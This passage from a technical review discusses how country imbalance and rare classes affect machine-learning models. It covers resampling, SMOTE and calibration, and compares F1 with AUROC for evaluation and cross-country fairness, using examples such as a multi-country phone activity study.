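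Grouping by continent can also hide differences between countries. After dynamic sampling by continent, the false-match rate was about 1 in 12,600 for Asia as a whole but 1 in 2,000 within China. Sampling by country helped reduce such differences. The dynamic version may have done worse because it repeated the few images from some countries too often.

Sampling by country slightly raised the rate of false rejections at the same overall false-match rate. It also widened the relative gap between men and women. Women's false-match rate had been about twice men's, and sampling by country lowered both rates but reduced men's by a larger proportion.

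The study shows that a country's small share of the data doesn't have to prevent good results, but Africa's 0.5% amounts to about 34,000 people. Repeating data from that many people is very different from repeating data from 42 students in Asunción. The researchers didn't test down-sampling, so the study can't show how much they gained by keeping all the European images.

### A shared model with a local part

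A single set of parameters can't fully suit countries where the same clues mean different things. A developer can instead train most of the model on data from all countries and adapt part of it to each one.

For the earlier example of countries that differ only by a constant, Rolf and colleagues show that the expected squared error of a linear model in country *g* is approximately

σ² × (1 + 1/n_g + d/n)

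where σ² is the noise, *d* is the number of features, n_g is the number of local examples and *n* is the total. With 100 features, a model trained only on Paraguay's 6,998 reports would have an error about 1.4% above the noise. A shared model with a Paraguayan constant would be only about 0.06% above it.

The advantage depends on the features having the same effects everywhere. If they don't, the developer can fine-tune more of the model on local data, but then has to estimate more parameters from few examples. Results can vary even between similar places. In Ho Chi Minh City, fine-tuning the English COVID-19 network worked better than training a new one, but in Hanoi it did not.

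### Choosing training data for one country

A model that has to work in only one country may not need data from elsewhere. *DataS3* (Hulkund, Maalouf and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for choosing the most useful part of a large dataset for a particular place. One of its tests uses the GeoDE photos of 40 kinds of objects and targets Nigeria and Indonesia because earlier models had done worst there.

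They compared training on all 53,000 photos in the pool with training on a subset from the target country's continent (African photos for Nigeria, Asian photos for Indonesia). They also trained on 500 photos from the target country alone. All the networks were pretrained on other images. The paper's main text and appendix number the two countries in opposite orders, so the table labels them A and B.

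| What training changed | Country | 500 local photos | All photos | Regional subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers of a ResNet-50 network | A | 87% | 89% | 92% |
| | B | 45% | 89% | 91% |
| A small set of added parameters in a vision transformer | A | 87% | 87% | 88% |
| | B | 44% | 89% | 86% |
| Only the last layer of a vision transformer | A | 85% | 90% | 8% |
| | B | 83% | 91% | 11% |

In the main experiment, which retrained all layers, models trained on the regional subsets did two to three points better than those trained on the full pool, using only about 5% of its photos. This advantage was not reliable, since a vision transformer, a more recent type of network, did worse when trained on the subset for country B than on the full pool.

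The very low scores in the last two rows are hard to explain. Hulkund and colleagues suggest that the subsets were too small for this method, but 500 local photos gave 85% and 83%. An error in the experiment seems more likely.

Methods that automatically select photos resembling a sample from the target country, or matching its labels, scored 88% to 90% in the main experiment, about the same as training on all the photos. Training on a subset helped much more with recognizing street trees in North American cities, where accuracy in one city rose from 35% to 86%. The mixture of trees differs greatly between cities, while Nigeria and Indonesia both have all 40 kinds of objects.

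Selecting a regional subset discards more data than down-sampling, but it keeps the most relevant examples instead of a random sample. The model is meant for one country, so a developer serving five countries would need five models.

### Collecting more data where it helps most

Weights can't replace missing data. Rolf and colleagues prove that when weights make up for a shortage of examples, a dataset of the same size with a better mix of countries can usually estimate the same weighted loss with less random error. If losses vary equally within every country, the best mix needs no weights. The developer should therefore collect more data from the countries that would otherwise need large weights.

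A developer can fit the scaling law to a small pilot sample and use it to choose the mixture, as in the earlier test with book reviews. The recommendations in that test were much steadier for small extensions of the pilot than for large ones. The highest recommended share of one genre was 82% for a new training set eight times the size of the pilot, 14% for one four times its size, 5% for one twice its size and 4% for one of the same size. It is therefore safer to collect data in stages and repeat the calculation after each one.

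The developer also has to decide what to collect. If a tenth of the variation comes from differences between students, doubling the reports from the same 42 students in Asunción would reduce the squared error of a Paraguayan average by less than 3%. Recruiting another 42 students who each file as many reports would halve the squared error.

Targeted collection can harm people in ways that error rates don't measure. Rolf and colleagues warn that it can subject a group to undue surveillance or bypass people's consent. For Paraguay to match Italy's number of participants in the phone study, 217 more people there would have to answer hourly questions and accept background recording for four weeks. Pressure to fill a quota could also make it harder for them to refuse.

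More data may not fix the problem either. If the list of activities doesn't fit daily life in Asunción, new reports will contain the same mistakes as the old ones. Rolf and colleagues point out that the best way to improve results for a small group may be a better model or better measurements. If a group's recommended share of the data is far larger than its share of the population, that is a reason to ask why the model needs so much data from that group.

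### What each option requires

| Option | Country labels in the training data | Country known when the model is used | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, repeating or partial balancing | Yes | No | No |
| Group DRO | Yes | No | No |
| Shared model with a local part | Yes | Yes | Only if local data are too scarce |
| Subset for one country | For a regional subset | Yes | A small local sample for automatic selection |
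| Targeted collection | Yes | No | Yes |

Checking whether any of these methods worked also requires country labels. Where they are missing, Bruveris and colleagues suggest estimating the country with a classifier or grouping similar images automatically. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* found that accuracy on the worst class was enough to choose the best balancing method on its three datasets. Worst-class accuracy is less likely to be enough for countries, because a model can do well on every activity overall and still fail in Paraguay.

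A model with country-specific parts needs a rule for which part to use when someone moves abroad. The phone of a Paraguayan student on exchange in Aalborg would report its location as Denmark, but the Paraguayan part might still fit the student's habits better.

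## How does country imbalance affect rare classes?

A training set can be laid out as a grid with a row for each country and a column for each class, so that each cell holds the examples of one class from one country. The total number of examples of a rare class can look adequate while some of its cells are nearly empty. Suppose an activity makes up 1% of the reports in every country of the phone study:

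| Country | All reports | Reports of the rare activity | After cutting every country to Paraguay's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 116,170 | 1,162 | 70 |
| Mongolia | 65,387 | 654 | 70 |
| UK | 20,238 | 202 | 70 |
| Denmark | 7,461 | 75 | 70 |
| Paraguay | 6,998 | 70 | 70 |
| All | 216,254 | 2,163 | 350 |

A 30% test split of Paraguay's 70 examples leaves about 49 for training and 21 for testing. If the model finds half of those 21, the standard error of its recall is about 11 percentage points, and it is larger if several of the reports come from the same student.

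Balancing the countries raises Paraguay's share of the rare examples from 3% to 20% only by removing examples from other countries. The removed examples would have helped if the activity looks similar in those countries and Paraguay. Assi and colleagues ranked the phone features by how well each one separated an activity from all the others. For shopping, steps or movement on foot came first in Italy, Mongolia and Denmark. In Paraguay the top two were weather apps and apps about cars, with walking a close third. The apps may reflect real local habits, but if few students in Asunción reported shopping, one or two of them could also have produced this result. In that case, a model might learn more about shopping in Paraguay from Italian examples than from local ones.

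### How the smallest samples shaped the list of activities

The reduction from 34 activities to 12, which Assi and colleagues made partly to lessen the class imbalance, took four forms:

| Change | Activities affected |
|---|---|
| Merged | Eating with cooking; social media with internet chatting |
| Dropped as too broad | Personal care, household care, games, hobbies |
| Dropped for lack of data in some countries | Listening to music; films, theatre and concerts; free-time study |
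| Dropped as fillers | "Nothing special", "other" |

The smallest countries' samples determined the third row. If each activity had needed at least 70 reports in each country, it would have had to make up 1% of the reports in Paraguay but only 0.06% of those in Italy.

Dropping a label also makes the task easier than it would be in real use. A student in Trento will still listen to music, and an app built on this model would have to label this as studying, resting or one of the other ten activities. The test data excludes such reports, so the scores overstate everyday accuracy, especially in countries where the dropped activities are common.

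Merging classes keeps the examples but can hide differences between countries. If students mostly cook in one country and mostly eat in canteens in another, "eating" covers different behavior in each. Assi and colleagues also warn that people may report the same walk as "walking" in one country and as "sport" in another where walking for fitness is popular. A country can then appear to have no examples of a class because they are under another label.

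### When the country becomes a clue to the class

A class that is rare in only some countries causes a different problem. Suppose shopping makes up 40% of the reports in country A and 2% in country B, and a certain pattern of phone data is three times as common during shopping as at other times. A report with this pattern has a 67% chance of being shopping in A but only a 6% chance in B. A model that recognizes the country and uses a threshold of 50% will label the report "shopping" in A and something else in B. It will therefore tend to raise false alarms in A and miss shopping trips in B.

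The rates can change, as with COVID-19 in Bedfordshire. If shopping was rare in B only because shops were closed during data collection, the model will keep missing it after they reopen.

*When More is Less* tested for this pattern of errors in chest X-rays. The researchers trained models on one hospital's data, then added data from a second hospital, and compared accuracy for sick and healthy patients at each. A rule based only on the hospital would correctly label sick patients where the disease is common and healthy patients where it is rare. These patients form the shortcut group, and everyone else is in the leftover group.

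Adding the second hospital lowered the worst group's accuracy in 47 comparisons. In 37 of these, accuracy rose in the shortcut group and fell in the leftover group, as one would expect if the model had started to rely on the hospital. The worst-served patients belonged to the leftover group in 44 of the 47.

For most diseases, the harm was greater when the disease was much rarer at the added hospital than at the original one. Pneumonia models often got worse, while models for an enlarged heart almost always improved. The researchers suggest that pneumonia is harder to see, which makes the hospital a more useful clue by comparison.

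### Balancing countries, classes or cells

Suppose country A supplies 10,000 reports and country B supplies 1,000, with the shopping rates above. Discarding reports can balance the data in several ways:

| Training set | A, shopping | A, other | B, shopping | B, other | B's share | Shopping's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 4,000 | 6,000 | 20 | 980 | 9% | 37% |
| Equal countries | 400 | 600 | 20 | 980 | 50% | 21% |
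| Equal classes | 4,000 | 3,456 | 20 | 564 | 7% | 50% |
| Equal countries and equal classes | 980 | 20 | 20 | 980 | 50% | 50% |
| Same shopping rate in both countries | 4,000 | 6,000 | 20 | 30 | 0.5% | 40% |
| Equal cells | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 50% |

Balancing the countries makes the classes less equal, and balancing the classes reduces B's share. The fourth training set is balanced by country and by class, yet the country alone gives the right label for 98% of its reports. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) used this kind of design deliberately. Its X-rays were split equally between two sites and between the classes, but most of the positive cases came from one site in the training set and from the other in the test set.

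The developer could make shopping equally common in both countries by discarding 95% of B's data, as in the fifth row, or by keeping only 80 reports in total, as in the last row. Cutting A's shopping reports to 122 would also achieve this, but it would remove 97% of the shopping examples.

Weighting the four cells equally instead makes each shopping report from B count 200 times as much as one from A. The effective sample size is then about 311 reports, compared with 80 for equal-sized cells, but 20 reports account for a quarter of the total weight.

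*When More is Less* equalized disease rates between pairs of hospitals by discarding mostly healthy patients. In the 47 comparisons where adding a hospital had made the result worse, balancing improved it 45 times, but only 33 of the balanced models beat a model trained on the original hospital alone. In the 61 comparisons where adding a hospital had helped, balancing made the result worse 26 times, probably because of the lost data. Balancing helped more consistently when the researchers kept the training set size fixed.

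### What resampling does to predicted probabilities

Developers often even out classes by undersampling the common class, by copying examples of the rare one, or by creating artificial examples with SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique). SMOTE takes a rare example x_i and one of its nearest neighbors from the same class, x_j, and places a new example at a random point on the line between them:

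x_new = x_i + λ (x_j − x_i), with λ between 0 and 1

All three methods make the class look more common than it is. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a report is shopping equal the strength of the evidence multiplied by the odds of shopping in the training data. Raising shopping from 1% to 50% of the training data multiplies those odds by 99. The model is then badly calibrated, because it predicts a probability of 84% for a report whose true probability is 5%.

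In *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification*, Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2026) prove that changing only the class shares shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every case. The ranking of cases therefore stays the same, at least for an ideal model.

Logistic regression comes close to this ideal in the simulations by van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They equalized the classes with each of the three methods and measured how far the log-odds were too high on new data:

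| Share of the rare class | Shift predicted by theory | Median shift in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.7 or more |
| 10% | 2.20 | 2.1 or more |
| 1% | 4.60 | 4.5 or more |

If the class makes up a fraction π of the resampled training data and π′ of the cases where people will use the model, this formula corrects a predicted probability p:

p_corrected = p r / [p r + (1 − p) s], where r = π′/π and s = (1 − π′)/(1 − π)

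With π = 0.5 and π′ = 0.01, a prediction of 84% becomes 5% again. In a country where shopping makes up 10% of reports, the same prediction becomes 37%. One model can therefore serve countries with different rates, as long as shopping produces similar phone data in all of them.

That condition often fails. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) points out that the causes of a disease are more common in some places than in others, so patients with the same diagnosis may look different. The correction can also count a country's rate twice, because a model that recognizes Paraguayan phones may already have adjusted its predictions to the rate in the Paraguayan training data. Equalizing the cells avoids this double counting by making π 0.5 in every country.

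Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured how much resampling harms the calibration of random forests and gradient boosting on five datasets. Liu sorted the predictions into ten ranges and calculated calibration error as the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies.

| Training | Calibration error | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.052 | 0.850 | 0.530 |
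| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 | 0.533 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 | 0.546 |
| Copying rare examples | 0.064 | 0.863 | 0.545 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 | 0.555 |
| SMOTE, then recalibration | 0.021 | 0.848 | 0.511 |

Undersampling had the highest F1 but by far the worst-calibrated probabilities. On the most unequal dataset, with 70 common cases for each rare one, it raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes most of this to the training set having only about 50 examples, because a control model trained on equally few did just as badly. But the control's training set also had equal numbers of each class, so the comparison can't separate the effect of having few examples from the effect of changing the class proportions.

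Recalibration, in the last row, fits a curve on separate examples to turn the model's outputs into realistic probabilities. It worked well for gradient boosting with SMOTE, but the formula did not reduce the calibration error. Liu's explanation is that SMOTE changes what the rare examples look like as well as how many there are. Another likely reason is that gradient boosting was almost as badly calibrated without SMOTE, and correcting for class shares can't fix errors that have other causes.

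### Is a suitable threshold enough?

The argument against correcting class imbalance is that lowering the classification threshold gives the same benefit without distorting the predicted probabilities. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues used data on 3,369 women with ovarian tumors, 20% of them malignant. Without any correction, their model found only about 30% of the cancers in the test data at a threshold of 50%. Lowering the threshold to 19% or resampling the data gave similar results, with sensitivities of 69% to 75% and specificities of 74% to 78%. AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with every method.

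A threshold also makes explicit how many unnecessary treatments are acceptable for each patient who needs one. Treating everyone with a risk above 10% means accepting up to nine, and this makes sense only if the probabilities are right.

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with eight kinds of model. Resampling lowered the median AUROC by 0.002 to 0.010 and made the probabilities less accurate. The one clear gain was in predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, where undersampling raised AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 but lowered the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.22 to 0.19. They tested only full balancing, so milder resampling might do less damage. They also describe simulations by Carriero and colleagues (2025) in which recalibration did not fully repair the models.

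Some recent evidence also supports correcting for class imbalance. SMOTE and class weights slightly raised average AUROC in Liu's experiments. Guéneau and colleagues found that adding artificial examples near the boundary between classes worked better than SMOTE-like methods on synthetic data. Their proof doesn't rule this out, because such examples change what the class looks like as well as its share. Real models can also differ from the ideal one. For example, the large networks relied less on shortcuts after down-sampling.

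The broadest recent test comes from Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*. On a popular dataset of credit-card fraud, neither a tuned threshold nor SMOTE improved a random forest. Across 45 other tasks, however, a tuned threshold raised F1 by an average of 0.059 over the four kinds of model, and SMOTE with a tuned threshold raised it by 0.076. Subtracting one gain from the other shows what SMOTE itself added:

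| Model | Gain from a tuned threshold | Gain from SMOTE and a tuned threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.035 | 0.170 | +0.135 |
| Random forest | 0.101 | 0.092 | −0.009 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.057 | 0.036 | −0.021 |
| Logistic regression | 0.044 | 0.005 | −0.039 |

SMOTE helped only the neural network. For the random forests that the phone studies mainly used, all of the benefit came from choosing a better threshold. However, 30 of the 45 tasks used synthetic data, and none involved countries.

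A wider review, *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), supports this reading. It found that new versions of SMOTE beat the original in 79% of the decided comparisons in their inventors' own papers, but that the gains shrank in independent studies when researchers used strong models and tuned thresholds. The review also estimates that 37% of applications resample the data before separating the test set, which can put near-copies of test examples into training and inflate the score. It still accepts that oversampling helps in some settings. *Resampling methods for class imbalance in clinical prediction models* describes a planned review of clinical studies from 2009 to 2024, which will examine whether sample size, imbalance and type of model explain when oversampling helps.

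SMOTE does little for a small country's rare cells. Standard SMOTE generates the same number of synthetic reports from each rare-class report, so in the 1% example only 3% of them would start from a Paraguayan report, and many of those could be interpolated towards an Italian one. Applying SMOTE to Paraguay alone would only interpolate between 49 training reports.

As in the COVID-19 studies, a single threshold doesn't suit both places where the class is common and places where it is rare. In the shopping example, equalizing the cells would give the same phone pattern a probability of 75% in both countries. Without balancing, an ideal model gives it 67% in A and 6% in B, so thresholds just below those values would flag the same reports as a threshold just below 75% would after balancing. Separate thresholds can therefore replace balancing if the model ranks reports well within each country.

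Tuning a threshold for Paraguay would be difficult, because setting aside a fifth of the 49 training examples would provide only about ten for tuning. Musayev suggests that a similar shortage explains why tuning helped less when the rare class made up under 1% of the data. The developer could instead set the threshold using the formula for changed prevalence, which requires only the activity's rate in Paraguay. The estimate of that rate from 6,998 reports is 1%, with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points if the reports are independent.

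## What do F1 and AUROC show and hide when a class is rare?

F1 can collapse for a rare class even when the model works exactly as well as before. Take a model that finds 80% of shopping reports (a recall of 0.8) and wrongly flags 10% of all other reports (a false positive rate of 0.1). On 10,000 reports, its results depend on how common shopping is:

| Prevalence of shopping | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision | F1 | AUROC |
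|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 5% | 400 | 100 | 950 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| 1% | 80 | 20 | 990 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.93 |

A single recall and false positive rate don't determine the AUROC, so the value of 0.93 assumes that the model's scores follow two bell curves of equal spread, one for shopping and one for everything else. Whatever its exact value, the AUROC is the same in all three rows.

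### Why F1 falls and AUROC stays put

If *r* is the recall, *f* the false positive rate and π the prevalence, then

precision = r π / [r π + f (1 − π)]

F1 = 2 r π / [(1 + r) π + f (1 − π)]

As shopping becomes rarer, the terms multiplied by π shrink towards zero. The term for false alarms, f (1 − π), grows slightly because there are more non-shopping reports to flag by mistake. Both scores therefore fall even though *r* and *f* have not changed.

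*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) expresses the same relationship as odds. The odds that a flag is right equal r/f multiplied by the odds of the class in the population. Here r/f is 8, so at a prevalence of 1% a flag's odds of being right are 8 to 99. For half the flags to be right, r/f would have to be 99. A model with a recall of 0.8 could then flag only about 0.8% of the other reports, instead of 10%.

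AUROC has no term for prevalence. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that it equals

AUROC = 1 − average false positive rate

where the average is over thresholds placed at the score of each positive case. This gives the same number as counting correctly ordered pairs. With ten times as many other reports of the same kind, ten times as many would score above a given shopping report, but the fraction would not change.

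AUROC can be far from the average of F1 scores that Assi and colleagues likened it to. A model that assigns scores at random has an AUROC of 0.5. If the class has a prevalence of 1%, the model's precision is about 0.01 at every threshold, so neither its F1 nor any average of its F1 scores exceeds about 0.02.

The better metric depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to message students whenever the model detects shopping needs to know how many messages would be wrong, which F1 reflects and AUROC doesn't. But if a researcher tests the same model on data from two months with different amounts of shopping, F1 would change even if the model separated shopping from other activities equally well in both, while AUROC would correctly stay the same.

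### Averaging over several classes

With twelve activities there are twelve F1 scores, one for each activity against all the others. Researchers usually combine them in one of three ways:

- **Macro average:** the plain mean of the class scores, so every class counts equally.
- **Support-weighted average:** a mean in which each class counts in proportion to its number of test examples, which is called its support.
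- **Micro average:** a single F1 calculated after adding up the correct labels, false alarms and misses of all classes. If every report has exactly one label, each mistake is a false alarm for one class and a miss for another, so the micro average equals ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a test has 700 reports of studying, 290 of eating and 10 of shopping. One model never predicts shopping and labels all 10 shopping reports "studying". A second model makes the same mistakes on studying and eating but gets all 10 shopping reports right.

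| | Never predicts shopping | Finds all shopping |
|---|---|---|
| F1, studying | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| F1, eating | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| F1, shopping | 0 | 1.00 |
| Micro average | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Support-weighted average | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Macro average | 0.56 | 0.90 |

A large change in a rare class's F1 has a large effect only on the macro average. The F1 of a class with 1% of the examples can contribute at most 0.01 to a support-weighted average, but up to 1/12, or 0.083, to a macro average over twelve classes. However, a class with ten test examples influences the macro average as much as a class with thousands, so a few lucky or unlucky predictions can move it noticeably.

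Assi and colleagues weight each activity's F1 by its number of examples, so a low overall score mainly reflects difficulty with common activities, although they write that it could reflect difficulty with rare ones. Their hybrid model for Mongolia has an F1 of 0.51. If it went from never recognizing an activity that makes up 1% of examples to recognizing it perfectly, that activity's own contribution would raise the score only to 0.52. The weighted AUROC would change even less, rising by 0.005 if the model went from guessing to ranking the same activity perfectly.

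A weighted average F1 can hide complete failure on the less common classes. In Mongolia, always predicting the most common activity scores 0.26, which implies that about 43% of the test reports there belong to that activity. This baseline has an F1 of zero on the other eleven activities, and its macro average would be only about 0.05.

### Does AUROC mislead when positives are rare?

Many researchers believe that AUROC makes models look too good on rare classes. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made an influential case for this view in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They simulated a model that finds half of 1,000 positive cases at a false positive rate of 16%. With 1,000 negative cases, it raises 500 correct alarms and 160 false ones. With 10,000 negative cases, it raises 1,600 false alarms for the same 500 correct ones, but its AUROC is still 0.8.

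The argument is still common. Liu and colleagues repeat it, as do Wu, Han and Yuan (2026) in *VAE-Inf*, a method for detecting rare cases. Guéneau and colleagues reject AUROC for tasks such as fraud detection, where a small false positive rate can still mean that most alarms are false. They prefer to set a limit on the share of alarms that may be false, find the highest recall the model can reach within that limit, and average that recall over all possible limits.

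False alarms matter most when acting on one is expensive or harmful. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) lists wasted money, overloaded staff and alarm fatigue, in which people who have seen too many false alarms start to ignore real ones.

Pollanen gives a more serious example. American courts use risk scores to help decide whether to detain defendants before trial, but typically only 2% to 5% of those released are arrested for a violent felony before their trial. In data from Broward County, Florida, the COMPAS risk score flagged 39.6% of the people later arrested for violence and 9.2% of the others. Those data define violence broadly, so 17.3% of people counted as arrested for it, and 47% of the flags were right. At a prevalence of 3%, with the same rates, only 12% of the flags would be right, and courts that detained everyone flagged would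 detain about eight people for each one who would have been arrested for violence. This assumes the score would separate people equally well under a narrower definition of violence.

In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) argue that none of this is a fault in AUROC. They simulated a weak, a medium and a strong model on 10,000 cases, of which 50%, 10% or 1% were positive. Apart from chance variation, each model's AUROC was the same at every prevalence, and the three models always ranked in the same order. At one threshold, though, a simulated model's precision fell from 0.87 when 10% of cases were positive to 0.39 when 1% were. Richardson and colleagues say AUROC doesn't hide this drop, because anyone who knows the recall, the false positive rate and the prevalence can calculate precision. On this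 view, AUROC measures only how well the model ranks cases, and too many false alarms are a reason to choose a higher threshold.

McDermott and colleagues add that the consequences of errors, not the rarity of the class, should determine the choice of measure. They mainly criticize the common advice to replace AUROC with AUPRC whenever a class is rare. Correcting the order of two neighboring cases improves AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, which is reasonable when nobody knows yet how people will use the model. Mistakes near the top of the ranking matter more if false alarms are very harmful, and mistakes near the bottom matter more if missed cases are.

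Richardson and colleagues are right that rarity doesn't inflate AUROC. But choosing a better threshold solves only part of the problem. Here is the model from the beginning again, with three thresholds and 100 shopping reports among 10,000:

| False positive rate | Found | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 990 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 1% | 42 | 99 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0.25% | 25 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

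Even with an AUROC of 0.93 throughout, the model has to miss three quarters of the shopping reports for half of its alarms to be right. A ranking of this quality is good enough for many purposes when half the cases are positive, but not when 1% are, and no threshold can change that. F1 is also limited here, because it is almost the same for the last two thresholds, although the model finds many more shopping reports at one and raises far fewer false alarms at the other.

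### Two ways the same AUROC can mean different things

Two models can have the same AUROC but differ greatly at the top of the ranking, which matters most for a rare class. Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated such a pair, both with an AUROC of 0.8. One can calculate from the distributions they used that, at a false positive rate of 1%, the first model finds 32% of the positive cases and the second only 4%. With 1,000 positive and 10,000 negative cases, both models would raise 100 false alarms, but the first would find about 316 positive cases and the second about 39.

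Richardson and colleagues recommend a partial AUROC for such cases. It counts only the part of the curve where the false positive rate is low, for example below 10%, and rescales the result so that random guessing still scores 0.5. They tested it on a model that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to their target. The model's full AUROC was only 0.02 higher than that of a simple baseline (0.89 against 0.87), but its partial AUROC was 0.07 higher. Like the full version, the partial AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, so it can't show how many positive predictions would be correct.

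AUROC can also rise because the test has become easier. Suppose a model that detects shopping has an AUROC of 0.80 on a test with 900 non-shopping reports. The researchers then add 9,100 reports from students who were asleep, and the model scores all of them lower than any shopping report. The AUROC rises to 0.98, but at any threshold high enough to exclude the sleeping students, the model finds the same shopping trips and raises the same false alarms as before. F1 at each of those thresholds is also unchanged, because F1 doesn't include true negatives.

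Richardson and colleagues saw this effect when they added easy negative cases to the antibody data. They think AUROC was correctly reflecting an easier task. They also think this effect explains the inflated values found in studies of where species live, since enlarging the map can add many places where the species obviously doesn't occur. A high AUROC for a rare class is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which negative cases the test included.

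### How the scores behave when a model only guesses

Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, measured how random predictions score. They varied the ratio of positive to negative cases from 99:1 to 1:99 and repeated the test 100 times at each ratio.

The average F1 was about 0.70 when nearly all cases were positive, 0.5 when the classes were equal and below 0.1 when 5% of cases were positive. A model that flags half of all cases at random would get close to these values, since its F1 is about π / (π + 0.5), where π is the share of cases that are positive. An F1 of 0.3 would therefore be worse than guessing when the classes are equal, but far better than guessing when 1% of cases are positive, where guessing gives about 0.02.

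A guessing model's AUROC stayed centered on 0.5 at every ratio but varied widely between runs. At the most extreme ratios, above-average runs exceeded the average by about 0.25 on average, so a guessing model could easily get an AUROC of 0.75. F1 typically varied by less than 0.05. Hermary and colleagues conclude that F1 is less likely to give a high score by luck. That is true for guessing models, but partly because their F1 for a rare class is so close to zero that it has little room to vary.

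The paper does not give the number of cases in each run, but the figure of 0.25 suggests that it was about 100. At a ratio of 1:99, a run of that size has one positive case. Random scores are equally likely to rank that case anywhere, so the AUROC is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the values above 0.5 average 0.75.

The large variation would then come from the small number of positive cases, not from the ratio itself. A standard formula gives the standard deviation of AUROC for random scores with n₁ positive and n₀ negative cases:

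SD = √[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀)]

| Positive cases | Negative cases | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 99 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 990 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 0.03 |

The last three rows have the same ratio, but the standard deviation falls from 0.29 to 0.03. With 100 positive cases among 10,000, AUROC is more stable than in a small balanced test.

### What to report for a rare class

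A single score isn't enough, because models with the same F1 can make very different errors. In the earlier example, an activity made up 1% of Paraguay's reports, or 21 of about 2,100 in the test set. Suppose one model finds 17 of the 21 and raises 208 false alarms, while another finds 2 and raises 6. Both have an F1 of 0.14. The first might suit an app that only suggests a label for the student to confirm, and the second might be better for one that interrupts people.

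Recall and precision distinguish these models, and the counts behind them show how much evidence there is. For the first model, a report could give:

| Measure | Count | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 17 of 21 | 81% | 60% to 92% |
| Precision | 17 of 225 | 8% | 5% to 12% |
| False positive rate | 208 of 2,078 | 10% | 9% to 11% |

The recall is very uncertain because it depends on only 21 reports. The false positive rate is much more certain, and most of the alarms are almost certainly false. Readers can use these counts to calculate the precision to expect at another prevalence, provided recall and the false positive rate stay the same. Pollanen recommends reporting precision at the threshold people will use, as well as AUROC.

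The intervals in the table are too narrow if a few students filed most of the 21 reports. *EventGPT* (2026), a study of models that predict bank customers' behavior, shows how to allow for this when calculating the uncertainty of an AUROC. The method adds up the influence of all of a customer's records on the AUROC, then measures how much these totals vary between customers. In simulated data with twelve related records per customer, the standard error was 0.0129 with this method and 0.0102 when records were treated as independent.

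Researchers can make a similar correction for recall and precision by repeatedly sampling students at random with replacement, keeping each student's data together, and recalculating the scores each time. This is still unreliable when only a handful of students reported the activity, so researchers should give the number of those students alongside the number of reports.

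## Which measures can compare a model's fairness across countries?

Suppose two countries each test the same number of people for a disease, and 80% of those tested in country A have it, compared with 20% in country B. A model assigns everyone in A a risk of 80% and everyone in B a risk of 20%, regardless of symptoms. It can't distinguish sick people from healthy ones within either country, so its AUROC is 0.5 in each, but its AUROC on the pooled data is 0.80.

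The difference comes from the pairs that each AUROC compares. A randomly drawn sick person comes from A 80% of the time, and a randomly drawn healthy person comes from B 80% of the time. A tie counts as half a correct pair:

| Sick person from | Healthy person from | Share of pairs | Order | Adds to AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% | Right | 0.64 |
| A | A | 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% | Tie | 0.08 |
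| B | B | 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% | Tie | 0.08 |
| B | A | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% | Wrong | 0 |

If the prevalences are *p* and 1 − *p*, with *p* the higher one, the same sum gives a pooled AUROC of p² + p(1 − p) = *p*, so this useless model's pooled AUROC rises as the countries' prevalences move further apart.

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, give the general formula:

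pooled AUROC = Σ_a Σ_b P(a | positive) × P(b | negative) × P(a positive from *a* scores above a negative from *b*)

With five countries of equal size and prevalence, only a fifth of the pairs compared by a pooled AUROC are of people from the same country. The other pairs can also pull the score down. If a model has an AUROC of 0.9 in each of two such countries, A and B, but gives everyone in B a higher score than anyone in A, its pooled AUROC is 0.70. Only a perfect pooled score guarantees the score within each country, because, as *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) points out, a pooled AUROC of 1 requires an AUROC of 1 within every group.

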